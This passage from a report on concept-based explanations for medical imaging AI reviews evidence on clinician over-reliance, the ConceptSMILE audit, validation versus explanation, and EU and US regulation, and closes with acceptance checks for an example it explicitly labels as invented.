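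The 2025 network also had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, whereas the 2024 network had derived the diagnosis from the signs. The signs that the 2025 network displayed may therefore not have been the reason for its diagnosis. They may still have helped the dermatologists notice something they had overlooked. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, but then the hospital should present it as a list of signs to check, not as the network's reasoning.

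The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes a study with a similar result for explanations based on typical examples. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the network's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations did not reduce it significantly further, and some clinicians did worse with them. The survey recommends testing whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations than with predictions alone, which is the right comparison for any claim that an explanation helps with individual patients.

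### When the prediction is wrong

Extra trust is useful only if it goes mainly to correct predictions. Doctors often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. An explanation meant to protect against wrong advice would have to counteract an effect of this size.

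Heat maps do not seem to stop clinicians from relying on a model's wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced this reliance. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a better algorithm for drawing heat maps might not help either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

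Concept-based explanations can have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) gave six radiologists explanations that combined scores for named visual attributes with typical examples. The radiologists found the explanations helpful, but the explanations could also increase their confidence in wrong predictions. The review by Ud Din and colleagues discusses this finding among the results for heat maps, so its account of concept-based methods is more favourable than the evidence supports.

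In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians agreed with 63 per cent of the wrong predictions when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9 per cent when they also saw the signs. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study neither establishes harm nor rules it out. Reliably detecting a rise from 63 to 68 per cent would take about 1,400 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each phase. The study had 1,714 decisions per phase, but most were on correct predictions.

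The clearest evidence that concepts can help people notice errors comes from outside medicine. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Some worked alone. Others saw only a CBM's prediction, the prediction with six concepts such as "time pressure", or the same display with concepts they could change. Each participant saw ten emails, and the model was wrong about two.

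| Support | Accuracy, all emails | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – |
| Prediction only | 81% | 55% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 68% |
| Prediction and adjustable concepts | 83% | – |

The dashes mark values not used in the comparison. Showing the concepts raised accuracy on the emails the model got wrong by 13 points, but the evidence is not strong (p = 0.047). The difference hardly shows in the overall figures because the model was wrong about only one email in five. In a clinic where a network errs in one case out of 20, the same benefit would add about 0.65 points to overall accuracy (0.05 × 13).

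Bogani and colleagues ran a second study, in which 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. They conclude from both studies that CBMs improve decisions when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively work with the model. Participants in the first study could check for themselves whether an email urged them to hurry. Clinical signs such as an atypical pigment network are much harder to check, and even experts often disagree about them, so the benefit may not carry over to dermatology.

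To measure over-reliance, a hospital should include enough wrong predictions in its test and count how many of them doctors accept with and without the explanation. Asking doctors how much they trust the system does not measure this. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

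### ConceptSMILE, an audit by covering parts of the image

A technical audit can find some faults before any doctor sees an explanation. *ConceptSMILE*, published in July 2026, tests whether concept values depend on the right parts of an image. The demonstration used 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The audit has five steps:

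1. Record the concept values for the original image.
2. Divide the image into about seven regions and make 50 altered versions, each with a different combination of regions blacked out.
3. Calculate how far each concept value shifts in each version.
4. Give more weight to versions that remain similar to the original.
5. Train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict the shifts from the regions that were blacked out. Its results show which regions each concept value depends on.

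The similarity weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two images in a separate vision model's representation and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The researchers compared concept values from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with values from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about the images. The table gives ranges across concepts and collections for the audit's final settings, except for fidelity, which is an average.

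| Measure | What it compares | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution accuracy (ranking, 0.5 is chance) | Important regions and reference labels | Lesions 0.18–0.37, vessels 0.59–0.91 | 0.48–0.56 in two collections |
| Fidelity (R²) | Shifts predicted by the surrogate and actual shifts | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | Amount of relevant evidence covered and size of the shift | 0.14–0.66 | Vessels 0.57–0.70, others 0.17–0.43 |
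| Stability (overlap, 1 is identical) | Explanations before and after adding a hospital logo | 0.25–0.99 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Consistency (standard deviation) | Repeated runs on the same image | Up to 0.010 | Up to 0.017 |

The demonstration included no diagnostic network, so "faithfulness" here refers only to the concept values. The audit can show that a value named "lesion" responds to the wrong part of the eye, but it cannot show whether a diagnosis depends on lesions.

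The measures often disagree. For MedSAM's lesions, the surrogate predicted the shifts well, with an R² of 0.84 to 0.89, yet the regions it marked as important matched the reference labels worse than a random ranking would have. Either the lesion values depended on the wrong regions, or the audit misidentified the regions they depended on. Repeated runs varied very little, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because a method can produce the same error every time. The audit may also be less reliable because, with only seven regions, a tiny lesion shares its region with a large area of healthy retina, and because black patches look unlike anything in a normal photograph.

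Some of the published results appear to be wrong. For the vision-language model, 22 of the 24 accuracy and F1 values for two collections match, to four decimal places, R² values that the paper reports elsewhere for fidelity. This is probably a copying error, so the table above leaves out the attribution results for both collections. The remaining results show that the audit can be run on two very different models and can expose weaknesses that a plausible explanation hides. They cannot be used to set pass marks, because *ConceptSMILE* proposes none and does not test whether explanations with better values lead to better decisions.

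### Validating the system or explaining it

Some researchers doubt that explanations are the right safeguard. As Chanda and colleagues recount, Ghassemi and colleagues argue that thorough testing, at the developer's own hospital and elsewhere, can address concerns about reliability without the problems that explanations bring. Rudin objects specifically to adding explanations to a finished network when the stakes are high. With a heat map, the doctor has to guess why a region matters, and a doctor who finds a suspicious sign there will assume that the network used it. Rudin instead proposes networks designed to be interpretable.

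Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important but reply that doctors also need to understand a prediction to trust it with good reason. Their network names the signs and marks where they are, which removes much of the guesswork that Rudin criticises. But the resulting trust may not be justified, because in their 2024 study trust rose without a significant gain in accuracy, and agreement with wrong predictions may also have risen.

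Models designed to be interpretable also need testing. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) points out that a deep network trained to produce explanations along with its predictions is still a black box, and that its explanations need to be validated afterwards. The leakage found in CBMs supports this point.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends methods that verify a system's behaviour over methods that explain it. Some clinicians seem content with this. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants, a developer was surprised that the clinicians did not demand detailed explanations. They looked at a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window of the recording and combined it with their own assessment. For one infant, the system predicted a risk of 76 per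 cent, but the clinicians concluded that the risk was low.

Validation is a better basis than an explanation for deciding whether to install a system, because it measures errors directly, whereas a hospital would have to infer them from an explanation. But validation finds only the faults that its test images can reveal. If every hospital in the test puts the same tag on children's X-rays, a network that relies on the tag will pass. A concept-based explanation can give researchers a reason to test the network on X-rays without the tag, which would show whether the network relies on it.

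Validation gives a model's error rate but does not identify which patients' predictions are wrong. The dispute is over whether explanations can help doctors do this for an individual patient. They would help if they led doctors to reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones. Bogani and colleagues' email study found that explanations led people to reject more wrong predictions, but the clinical studies have not found this effect. Until one does, a hospital has no good reason to treat concept-based explanations as a safeguard against wrong diagnoses.

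### What the law requires

Neither European nor US law requires a concept-based explanation. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users such as hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

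As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to August 2028 at the latest. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but only for a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not diagnostic devices in general.

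The EU's data protection regulation has special rules for decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, and these rules protect the person affected. They normally don't apply to a dermatologist who uses a prediction as one piece of evidence. Chanda and colleagues therefore overstate the regulation when they write that it requires all decisions based on algorithms to be interpretable by the end user.

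In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so adding a concept-based explanation to an image network does not exempt it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles, which recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, where possible, how it reaches its results.

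Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators not to assume that any explanation makes a system safer, because the evidence does not support this. A manufacturer that adds a concept-based explanation to meet a transparency requirement should have to show that the explanation is correct.

### Acceptance checks for an invented example

The table collects the checks for an **invented example**, in which a hospital wants to know whether its melanoma network relies on irregular streaks. The hospital has 40 concept images with irregular streaks and 40 reference images with regular ones. Each image comes from a different patient, and half of each group are melanomas. Brackets contain 95 per cent intervals. In the last column, "evidence" means that the limit follows from the data or a proof, and "judgement" means that somebody had to choose it.

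| Check | Figure to report | Result that should stop use | Invented result | Basis of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | Kappa between two experts | Below 0.4 | 0.58 | Judgement |
| Probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen patients, and with shuffled labels | Within the range of 95% of shuffled runs | 0.75 (0.65–0.83); 95% of shuffled runs below 0.60 | Evidence |
| Match with the network's usual images | Error ε of a classifier that separates them from the concept set | Probe error + 1 − 2ε is 0.5 or more | ε = 0.42, sum = 0.41 | Evidence, ignoring sampling error |
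| Usual companion | Accuracy on benign lesions with irregular streaks | Interval entirely below overall accuracy | 12 of 20 right, 0.60 (0.39–0.78) | Evidence |
| Overlap | Highest similarity to another concept's CAV, and between CAVs from different patients | The two are about equal | 0.12 and 0.31 | Judgement |
| Sampling error | TCAV score, with patients resampled | Interval includes 0.5 | **0.74 (0.38–0.95)** | Evidence |
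| Chance findings | Permutation p-value, corrected for all concepts tried | Above 0.05 | **0.12 before correction for six concepts** | Judgement |
| Layers | Agreement between layers chosen in advance | 0.5 or less | 7 of 8 on one side, 0.75 | Judgement |
| Retraining | Retrained networks with the same result | Any reversal, if the claim covers more than the installed network | 4 of 5 | Judgement |
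| Altered inputs | Fall in predicted melanoma risk when the streaks are edited out, minus the fall after a control edit | Interval includes zero | **0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09)** | Evidence |
| Leakage (CBMs only) | Class accuracy after training with shuffled concept labels | Clearly above chance | Not applicable | Evidence |
| Doctors' decisions | Wrong predictions accepted with and without the explanation | Rise could exceed a margin set in advance, here 3 points | **61% and 56%, a rise of 5 points (−4 to 14)** | Judgement |

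The results in bold should rule out clinical use of the explanation. The probe detects something that separates irregular from regular streaks, so the network probably encodes the difference. But another sample of patients could have produced a score on the other side of 0.5, and editing out the streaks had no clear effect. The hospital therefore can't say whether the network relies on irregular streaks. A developer can keep the explanation as a hypothesis, but it should not be included in an application for approval or shown to doctors.

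Passing some of these checks is only weak evidence that an explanation is reliable. An explanation fails the check for the usual companion only if accuracy drops clearly, and 20 images would be too few to detect a moderate drop. The limit for overlap is especially uncertain, because even a small similarity between CAVs can produce a misleading score. Even the limits marked as evidence depend on the conventional 95 per cent level. Nobody appears to have tested whether explanations that pass checks like these lead to fewer diagnostic errors.

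The hospital should set the limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to change them. In this example, it should next collect more concept images from new patients. With 160 patients in each group instead of 40, the random error in the CAV would be about half as large. If the interval for the score then excluded 0.5, the hospital would still have to repeat the edited-image test with more edited images.
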